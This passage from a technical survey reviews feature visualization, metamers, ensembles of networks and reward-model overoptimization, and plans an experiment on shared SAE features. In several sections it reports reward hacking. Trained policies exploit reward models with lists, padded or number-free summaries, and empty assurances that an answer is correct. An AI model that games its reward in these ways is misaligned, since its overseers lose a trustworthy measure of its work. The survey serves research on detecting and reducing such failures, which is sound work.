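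Reward models trained with different seeds differ more when the seed changes pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, which also changed the sample of pretraining text, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed with each other more, including on answers that a search had selected for their high scores from one of them. Averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than averaging models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The models in Coste and colleagues' groups varied only in fine-tuning, through the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

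Models with different labels do not necessarily make independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models with the same developer or architecture agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models. Tieman and Markou note that models from different developers still choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Sharing features may also conflict directly with having independent errors. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) observe that independently trained models tend to learn similar features, which leads to common failures. When they trained networks to have dissimilar internal representations, the networks' errors overlapped slightly less. If shared features lead to shared errors, the networks that agree best about dogs could have the highest $r$, and averaging over them would help least.

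The experimenter can use the ladder to choose the features or the models to average, and it is easy to change both by accident. If the seed condition used latents that recur across seeds, and the architecture condition used latents that recur across architectures, the two conditions would test different latents. It would be better to fix one set of latents that recur at every step and vary only the models in the average. With $M=4$, this takes one base network and three companions for each of the four steps, or 13 networks. At five SAEs per network, the experimenter would have to train 65 SAEs before the first search. The design also limits the test to the most widely shared latents, for which the hypothesis makes its strongest prediction.

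## Optimizing images against one model or several

All five arms of the comparison use the same search, and its settings affect how many spurious solutions it produces. Several published image experiments show how much these settings matter. A 2025 study comes close to the missing experiment by optimizing images against single networks and against groups of networks, then testing the resulting images on other networks.

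### The search step by step

To maximize the dog latent, the experimenter repeats one update many times:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert},\qquad g_t=\nabla_x\big[a(x_t)-\lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

The gradient $g_t$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. Dividing it by its length gives every step the same size, $\eta$.

The starting image $x_0$ can be random noise, plain grey or a photograph. Noise and grey favour no particular object. For a dog feature, starting from a photograph without a dog makes some failures easy to spot. If the photograph shows a bridge, and the image still looks like that bridge after the activation has risen tenfold, the result is an adversarial example. Searches from different starting images can end in different places, so each feature needs several starts, and every arm of the experiment should use the same ones.

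Large steps overshoot and very small steps barely change the image, so experimenters often start with large steps and shrink them.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps, but two latents will then usually finish at different activations. Stopping at a chosen activation makes the scores equal, but the images can end up at different distances from their starting points. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) added features to photographs and stopped as soon as the chosen feature exceeded every other feature in the layer, so a feature with strong competitors is optimized for longer. For the dog experiment, it seems safer to run one long search and save the image at regular intervals, so that a judge can later estimate the spurious rate at each level of optimization pressure.

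### How a penalty can hide the failures

A common choice for the penalty $R$ is total variation, which sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckled noise. To illustrate the effect of the weight $\lambda$, suppose the search can end at one of two images, whichever has the higher penalized score. A dog picture has a penalty of 1 and activates both the model-specific and the shared latent at 8. A noise pattern has a penalty of 10 and activates the model-specific latent at 20 and the shared latent at 12.

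| Weight $\lambda$ | Model-specific latent: dog / noise | Search ends at | Shared latent: dog / noise | Search ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 20 | noise | 8 / 12 | noise |
| 1 | 7 / 10 | noise | 7 / 2 | dog |
| 2 | 6 / 0 | dog | 6 / −8 | dog |

The shared latent is more robust in this example, but the difference appears only at weights between 0.44 and 1.33. At $\lambda=2$ neither latent produces noise, so an experimenter would wrongly report that sharedness makes no difference. Using $\lambda=0$ for the shared latent and $\lambda=2$ for the model-specific one would reverse the result. The experiment should therefore apply the same penalty in every arm, to activations on a common scale, and run at several weights, including zero. The weight at which a latent stops producing noise (here 0.44 or 1.33) would be a good measure of robustness.

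An experimenter can also search the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. The generator $G$ turns a short code $w$ into an image, and the goal is to find the code that maximizes $a(G(w))$. The space of codes is called the generator's latent space, which is unrelated to SAE latents. A generator trained on photographs produces images that resemble photographs, so the search can't reach the noise pattern. It can still end at a realistic lawn with no dog if the dog latent also responds to grass. A judge who asked only whether the image looked natural would miss this failure.

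Thasarathan and colleagues used MACO instead of a generator to restrict their search. MACO changes only the phase of an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern's magnitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its peaks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the results in the space of natural images. Since the search can't strengthen the fine patterns, it can't produce much high-frequency noise.

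Some networks give clearer images than others, even with MACO. In the experiments in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), people found a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other) harder to interpret than two convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. The arms should therefore use the same mix of architectures as well as the same penalty.

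### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Engstrom and colleagues avoided penalties altogether because, with a penalty, it is hard to separate what comes from the network from what comes from the assumption about how images should look. They maximized single features in the second-to-last layer of two kinds of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. One kind had ordinary training, which minimizes the loss $L_\theta$ on images $x$ with labels $y$. The other had adversarial training, which minimizes the loss on the worst small perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

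$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the standard network, the search easily found images that strongly activated a feature, but most looked meaningless and many still resembled the starting image. In the adversarially trained, or "robust", network, the same search produced recognizable patterns such as stripes or red limbs. The pattern for a given feature was the same across different starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most. Adding random shifts and rotations to the search improved the standard network's images, but they remained much harder to interpret than the robust network's.

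In a second experiment, the researchers altered one photograph to bring its activations in this layer close to another's, much as Klabunde and colleagues did later, and varied how far the pixels could move. Small changes were enough in the standard network, but the robust network required a limit much larger than the perturbations used in its training.

The evidence on maximized features consists of example images, with no count of failures and no test with human viewers. The examples do show that the training method can have a very large effect on the search's outcome. If the shared dog latent came from a robust network and the model-specific one from a standard network, the training method could easily account for the whole difference between them.

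### One image per model for the same latent

Thasarathan and colleagues use the universal SAE in a method they call coordinated activation maximization. For a latent $k$ and each model $i$, the method finds a separate image $x_*^{(i)}$ that maximizes $z_k^{(i)}$, the latent's activation as computed by that model's own encoder.

Thasarathan and colleagues show maximized images for latents that respond to curves, crosses, brown grass, round objects, objects seen from above and keypads. The images were plausible for all three models, but the simpler concepts appeared at a much larger scale in DinoV2's images. These results are purely qualitative, and the paper shows no maximized images for a comparison group of model-specific latents.

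The method could become a test of the hypothesis with a few changes. The experimenter would add model-specific latents from SAEs trained on one model at a time, run every search from several starts, and repeat it with weaker restrictions and with none. Each image for a shared latent could also go to the other two models. If $q_k^{(j)}$ is a high percentile of the latent's activation in model $j$ on ordinary photographs, the ratio

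$$T_{ij}=\frac{z_k^{(j)}\big(x_*^{(i)}\big)}{q_k^{(j)}}$$

measures how strongly model $j$ responds to the image made for model $i$. An image with a ratio of 3 in DinoV2 and 0.1 in SigLIP probably exploits something peculiar to DinoV2.

The transfer ratio exists only for shared latents, so the main judge would have to assess whether the image contains the concept, which works for both shared and model-specific latents. The transfer ratios would then help explain failures among the shared latents.

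### Metamers

Most of the published evidence on searches against several models comes from metamers. A metamer is an input that differs from a reference input but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. The term comes from research on colour vision, in which two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. To make a metamer of a dog photograph $x$, the experimenter usually starts from noise and minimizes the relative mismatch at layer $l$:

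$$d(x')=\frac{\lVert f_l(x')-f_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert}$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations at that layer. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big[x'_t-\alpha\,\nabla d(x'_t)\big]$$

If a step takes the image outside the allowed set $S$, the projection $\Pi_S$ moves it to the nearest point in $S$. In an adversarial attack, $S$ contains only images very close to the original. For metamers, $S$ is usually so large that the projection has little effect.

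Suppose a metamer of the dog photograph looks like noise. Every feature in the layer, including any dog neuron, still has nearly the same value as it did for the photograph. The metamer is therefore a spurious solution for all of them at once, at ordinary activation levels.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, use a standard result from linear algebra to count the directions in which an input can change while a network's activations stay nearly the same. An input with $D$ numbers has $D-r$ such free directions, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix of derivatives. They study networks that process graphs, but the result also applies to images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. For a layer with 2,048 activations, the rank is at most 2,048, so at least 148,480 directions are free. Matching such a layer in four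 networks at once still leaves at least 142,336. Which directions stay free therefore matters more than how many. If a group of networks produces more recognizable metamers than one network does, the group must be blocking the changes that turn a picture of a dog into noise.

### What people recognize in metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated metamers from several layers of many vision and hearing models and tested whether people could recognize them. Each image search started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps, with a maximum step length that began at 1 and halved every 3,000 steps. Many layers set negative values to zero, where the gradient vanishes, so the researchers set the derivative to 1 at the layer they were matching. A similar change might help a search that starts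 with an SAE latent switched off.

They also checked that each search had succeeded. On three measures, the metamer had to match the original more closely than any of a million random pairs of training examples matched each other, and the model had to give the metamer and the original the same label. Few studies of maximized features include a similar check, and the dog experiment would need one because a search that got stuck could otherwise look like a robust feature.

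The 400 original photographs came from 16 categories, such as dog, boat and clock. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise mask, and then picked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The 12 image experiments had 270 participants, about 20 in each. In the hearing experiments, 120 participants heard two-second clips and identified the word in the middle from a list of 793.

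The vision models included five standard networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognized metamers from early layers well and metamers from the last layers at close to chance. Each model recognized its own metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

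Feather and colleagues tested several explanations for why people failed to recognize many metamers. Late-layer metamers were about as hard to recognize when the networks were trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. Poor matching was not the cause either, because the activations usually had a correlation close to 1 with their targets, and the remaining variation did not predict which metamers people recognized.

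In one standard network, a smoothness penalty made metamers somewhat easier to recognize, but they remained less recognizable than those from an adversarially trained network without the penalty. The penalty also made the activations harder to match, and with the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers at the earliest layer passed the researchers' checks. Images stayed close to grey at the usual step size, so the researchers also tested a starting step 16 times larger. A penalty can change both how the images look and what proportion of searches succeed, so studies need to report both.

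Adversarial training produced the largest improvement. For every robust vision model, people recognized the metamers more often than those from the corresponding standard model. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. Metamers from the late layers of robust models were still less recognizable than photographs. The 16-option task also overstates how recognizable they are, because people can sometimes guess the right category from a badly distorted image.

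Models that were more resistant to adversarial attack did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision models, resistance and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were equally resistant, yet people recognized the metamers of one far more often. A feature's resistance to small perturbations is therefore a poor predictor of what optimizing images against it will produce.

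### Recognition by other models

Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to the other models. Other networks mostly failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but they did better with those from robust networks. The researchers concluded that standard networks are insensitive to differences that other networks and people detect, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. If adversarial training had replaced them with new ones, other networks would not have recognized the metamers better.

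Across 219 layers of the vision models and 144 layers of the hearing models, average recognition by other models closely followed human recognition. The researchers call the correlation strong and suggest using other models to screen quickly for bad metamers. This is encouraging for the dog experiment, but the correlation is between layer averages. Metamers from early layers are easy for both people and models to recognize, and those from late layers are hard for nearly all of them, which alone would produce a strong correlation. The correlation doesn't establish that models and people agree about individual late-layer images, and judging single optimized images requires that agreement.

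Other models recognized metamers of the standard speech network more easily than metamers of the standard vision network. Feather and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the speech models began with the same fixed simulation of the inner ear. Models can therefore recognize one another's optimized inputs because they share a built-in part, even if they have learned nothing in common.

### Metamers for groups of networks

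*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether optimizing images to match several networks at once would preserve what the task requires and remove the quirks of single networks. This is the closest existing version of the experiment this reference describes. The study used six sets of networks, all trained on ImageNet with labels.

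| Set | Networks | Late-layer metamers |
|---|---|---|
| Single CNN | VGG19 | Unrecognizable |
| Single transformer | ViT-B | Unrecognizable |
| CNNs | ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | Recognizable, with some noise |
| Robust CNNs | Robust versions of ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet and ResNet-18 | Recognizable, with a checkerboard pattern |
| Transformers | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S | Neither natural-looking nor recognizable |
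| Robust transformers | Robust versions of the same four | Natural-looking but poorly recognized |

The search started from a nearly uniform grey image. It ran ten steps to improve the match with one network, then ten for the next, and so on, for 4,000 rounds. The step size fell gradually from 1 to 0.005. The researchers matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, which they call early, middle and late.

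Optimizing an image against each network in turn, in small steps, is roughly the same as minimizing the sum of the mismatches. This is an easier setting for a group than maximizing mean activation. No mismatch can be negative, so the sum is close to zero only if every network matches. The mean activation, however, can be high when only one network responds, as with the noise pattern that scored 9, 0, 0 and 0. The success of groups in matching is therefore closer to evidence for optimizing the minimum activation than for optimizing the mean.

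Each set's metamers were tested on the networks in a pool of 31 that had not been used to make them, about 25 on average. The score was the proportion of metamers that a test network classified correctly. Averaged over the test networks, it was 0.48 for early layers, 0.55 for middle layers and 0.42 for late layers, with a standard deviation above 0.2 in each case. In most earlier experiments, scores for late layers had stayed below 0.2. Scores for the CNN and robust CNN sets remained high at late layers.

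The researchers also drew 100 random sets of 2 to 10 networks, mixing robust and standard ones, and made metamers for 80 images at the middle depth. The average score was 0.75. They then compared sets with and without each network. If the reported spread of 0.10 is the spread between sets, differences below about 0.05 could easily be chance. Only three networks made a clearly larger difference: robust versions of Swin-B (0.118), ViT-B (0.089) and Wide ResNet-50 (0.083). Two of these are transformers, so robust transformers seem to help a mixed group even though a group made up only of them scores poorly. The paper's text reports that transformers lowered recognition, but its table has no negative values, so the smaller entries are hard to interpret.

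### How far the ensemble result goes

The main result was that late-layer metamers stayed recognizable when they were optimized against groups of CNNs. This fits the hypothesis that features shared by several networks are closer to what matters in the world, but the design leaves several other explanations open.

VGG19, the only CNN used alone, is not in the CNN group. Lukas and colleagues sensibly chose it as the baseline because earlier work had found it the best architecture for visualizing features. But the group and VGG19 differ in architecture as well as in the number of networks, so the group's success might come from one especially good member. Optimizing images against each of the group's four CNNs alone would test this. Such a test matters most for the robust groups, because they have no single-network baseline and Feather and colleagues had already found that single robust networks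 give better metamers.

The number of steps may also have differed. The settings list 40,000 steps in total, or 4,000 rounds of ten steps for one network. If each of four networks had that many, the group's image went through 160,000 updates. A metamer search moves from noise towards the target, so a longer search could make the image more recognizable.

The pool of 31 networks was mostly CNNs, with 22 CNNs and eight transformers. For images optimized against the transformer set, up to 22 of the 27 remaining networks were CNNs, and the four remaining transformers were all robust versions. For images optimized against the CNN set, at most 18 of the 27 were CNNs. The transformer set's poor score may come partly from testing its images mostly on a different kind of network. A fairer test would report a separate average for each family of test networks. The pool also contains two networks with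 random weights, which would lower every average if the researchers included them in the tests.

The experiment had no human participants. Lukas and colleagues relied on the agreement between models and people that Feather and colleagues had found, their own impression of the images, and nine automatic measures of image quality. Their results suggest that the judging networks can be wrong about individual images. The metamers of the robust transformers looked natural but scored low, and the researchers note that small changes in an image can mislead the judging networks while people still recognize it easily. Testing these metamers on people could change the conclusion about them.

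Metamers can also score high because they are close copies of the original photographs. According to Lukas and colleagues, the metamers of the robust groups look almost like exact reconstructions of the originals. Feather and colleagues had pointed out that a network that copied its input would pass the metamer test perfectly, since its metamers would be copies of the photograph. Matching four networks at once might preserve so much detail that the image has to look like the photograph, which would make it recognizable even if none of the networks had isolated anything like "dog". To check for this, the experimenter could measure how far each metamer is from its original and compare recognition at equal distances.

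The largest difference between this experiment and the dog search is that a metamer matches thousands of activations at values that occur in ordinary photographs, whereas activation maximization pushes one activation as high as possible and leaves the rest free. The dog search therefore has many more ways to raise its target activation without producing a dog, and it is designed to push that activation beyond its ordinary range, so extremal failures should be more frequent there. A group of networks could produce recognizable metamers and still produce noise when someone maximizes their shared dog latent.

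The study also did not sort features into shared and model-specific ones. It compared groups of networks with single networks, so it measures the effect of optimizing against several models, not the effect of a feature being shared. A direct test would need few changes. It could keep the same networks, alternating search and pool of judges, but optimize the activation of one latent instead of the match to a whole layer. It would also optimize against each network alone, once for a shared latent and once for a model-specific one.

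### Other recent ways to search

Later metamer studies have varied the search or the kind of network more than the number of networks. Xu and colleagues made metamers for one graph network at a time and found that standard designs tolerate extreme changes to a graph. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) let human viewers steer the search. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplied the directions in which to change a photograph, and a computer made new images within seconds, adjusting the size of the change depending on whether the participant could tell them from the original. For the dog experiment, this could provide a measure of pressure based on how far a search can move before people notice a change.

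The outcome can also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free method to find images that leave a network's activations nearly unchanged, and compared them with ordinary gradient-based metamers. For late layers of a standard network, the other networks recognized the gradient-free images far more often than the metamers, even though the gradient-free images were further from the original photographs at every depth. The noise in late-layer metamers is thus partly due to the gradient search, which seems to find unusual directions that other methods miss. A gap between shared and model-specific features found with gradient search might shrink or disappear with a gradient-free method, so a thorough experiment would use both.

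## Optimizing text against learned rewards

Text is made of discrete words, so a search can't adjust it slightly the way a gradient search adjusts the pixels of an image. Searches over text therefore usually generate answers with a language model and change which ones it outputs. Most try to raise the score of a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. These experiments give better measurements than the image experiments of how failures grow with optimization pressure, and of how much it helps to average over models that are more or less independent. Only a few recent experiments use features as the reward.

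### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the kept answers follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary answers. The usual formula for the KL divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see where it comes from, let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-$n$ answers, which is $\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$, with $\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=-1/n$.

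With $n=16$, the result is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With $n=64$, it is $4.16-0.98$, or about 3.2 nats. Each result can be pictured as a top slice of the model's answers, just small enough that drawing every answer from it would give the same KL divergence.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Equivalent top slice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
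| 64 | 3.17 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.3% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.005% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ becomes. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice, which is true of long answers but not of one-word answers. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is 0.008 nats for $n=64$ and $\delta$ of one in a million.

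Each extra nat of pressure takes almost three times as many samples, so best-of-n becomes expensive quickly. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model's weights. The model being trained, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Thousands of rounds follow. The usual objective has a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$:

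$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In theory, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more pressure. If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4 with $\lambda=0.1$ and about 55 with $\lambda=0.05$.

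KL divergence is a poor common scale for best-of-n and reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning uses much more of it for the same gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot. When the researchers plotted true quality against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher quality. For comparing shared and model-specific features, it seems best to treat the two methods as separate experiments, each of which could report results against both KL divergence and the standardized score.

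### A large reward model in place of the truth

Finding out when optimization starts to do harm requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this expense in 2022 by using a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human ratings. The researchers used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

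As pressure increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

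The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the peak is at 2.8 nats of KL divergence, or $n\approx 43$, where the gold score is 0.83. The score falls to 0.66 at $n=1{,}000$ and returns to zero at about $n=180{,}000$. An experiment that stopped at $n=16$ would show only improvement.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training labels also raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not make the problem worse, since the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

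The same form of curve could be fitted to each arm of the feature experiment. The 2022 study attributes $\beta$ mainly to extremal failures, so the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts a smaller $\beta$ for shared features. A difference only in $\alpha$ would be weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because a more accurate feature would also produce it.

The gold model is a convenient substitute for the truth, but it has the same architecture as the proxies, which were trained on its labels. If the gold model and a proxy both reward long-winded answers, the gold score will not fall when the answers get longer. The design also does not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

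*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar deterioration at high KL divergence in direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also describes experiments in which developers repeatedly retrained the reward model on fresh human feedback. This slowed the deterioration, but each round helped less. The 2022 study had predicted these diminishing returns. In its formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same distance over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen.

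*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. True performance grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Performance therefore improves with pressure up to a point that depends on the amount of data, then levels off. The formula fitted the results closely, with 97% to 99% of the variance explained. Because $M$ enters through its logarithm, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\ln M$ only from 6.9 to 11.5. The formula has no falling part, so it doesn't replace the earlier curve as a description of what happens when somebody optimizes too hard.

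### Reward models that differ in one seed or two

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with reward models that also differed in their pretraining seed. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

The experiments covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing articles without adding unsupported claims. The first two used human preferences as training data. For the third, the reward models learned to judge whether a source text supports a statement.

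One test measured how much of an apparent improvement remains when other reward models score the same text. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The gain was 1.96 (89% as large) when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 (76%) when scored by models from other pretraining runs. Changing the pretraining seed therefore exposes about twice as much of the error as changing the fine-tuning seed.

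The two percentages barely changed from $n=2$, where they were 90% and 76%. The regressional formula predicts a constant share, so these results show no sign of extremal failure up to 3.2 nats. But all the reward models learned from the same labels, so this test would not detect errors they share.

Averaging five reward models modestly improved best-of-n. A larger reward model trained on the same labels scored the chosen summaries against those of the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with the average of five that differed in pretraining seed. On the assistant task, with the best of 32 answers, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

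The differences became much larger under reinforcement learning, which moves further from the original policy. The table shows the larger reward model's scores for answer quality on the assistant task when the smallest reward models supplied the reward.

| Reward | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
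| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

At the strongest penalty, the three rewards gave nearly equal quality, so testing only that setting would have suggested that independence hardly matters. At the weakest penalty, quality had passed its peak for all three, but had fallen much less for the models with different pretraining seeds. The 3-billion-parameter reward models were more robust. With the mean of five from different pretraining runs, quality was still rising at $\lambda=0.01$.

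Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the trained policies had changed and found five habits that averaging did not prevent:

- On the assistant task, about half the answers took the form of a list, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- The same summaries also copied passages from the post that were about twice as long.
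- Article summaries became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

The last two habits are an easy way to avoid unsupported claims, and every reward model in the group scored them highly, which is probably why averaging helped little on that task. In the Reddit data, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models in an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad answers. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes the ensemble look confident.

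The reward for lists is awkward for the feature hypothesis because it is a shortcut, yet it appeared in several separately pretrained models and so would pass a test for recurrence. However, these models shared an architecture, a text source and a set of labels, and differed only in seed and text sample. The result doesn't show whether models with less in common would also learn this reward.

### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

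Less closely related models make less similar errors. *Co-RL* (2026), which trains groups of language models together without labelled answers, measured how often two models are right or wrong on the same problems. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Compared with pairing a model with a copy of itself, pairing it with a model from the same family lowered kappa by 0.04 and 0.07 in two tests. Pairing it with a model from a different family, with another architecture and other pretraining data, lowered kappa by 0.18 and 0.16.

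That may still not be enough to protect a reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems without the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator model would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final result and giving empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

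Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from three other families (Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. Averaging log-probabilities is a fairly cautious objective because one very low probability pulls the average down sharply. If three evaluators give a solution a 90% chance of being correct and the fourth gives 1%, the average is −1.23, worse than the −0.69 for a solution that all four put at 50%. To raise the reward, the policy had to find patterns that most of the evaluators rated highly, so the collapse is stronger evidence of shared weaknesses than a collapse under a plain average of probabilities would have been. Showing the evaluator the true answer for only 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

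Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal a weakness that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, its scores are the same as if it were 2 points better and the judges had made no mistake. An experimenter needs outside information about quality to tell the two cases apart. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, and averaging already reduces those.

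They also tested five judges from three families on 320 mathematics problems, picking the best of up to 32 solutions. In the largest test, all five together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and they overstated the quality of the chosen solution less. No other rule for combining the scores, including taking the minimum, clearly beat the mean. The policy was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences were hard to detect. In an earlier audit, a group of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which by the averaging formula implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation is probably lower, because the quality estimate came from another judge, whose mistakes look like errors that the four share.

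*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a proxy close to the true reward on the original model's outputs also gives similar results after training, and derives how fast averaging brings the proxy closer. In practice, adding ensemble members can soon stop helping. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) split a fixed total of 16 generated answers per problem among several copies of a policy, which together supplied the reward. Results improved only slightly from two copies to four and stopped improving at eight, partly because each copy then produced only two answers. The copies were also a weak form of ensemble because they had started from the same weights.

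Some developers reduce the compute an ensemble needs by giving several members a common backbone. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions a comparison in which members with small adapters throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members with only separate output layers. In the feature experiment, shared-backbone ensembles would suit the arm that averages several detectors within one model, but they can't replace the independently pretrained models in the other arms.

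### Probes on a model's own features as the reward

The experiment closest to optimizing text against a feature is in *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026 by Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. The reward came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations. The idea is that a model often represents internally whether a claim is doubtful, even when its answer does not express doubt.

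The questions came from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A much larger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the training examples for four probes. At training time, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer, and one probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
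3. If that probability is high, the policy has to reconsider the claim in a separate exchange. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it.
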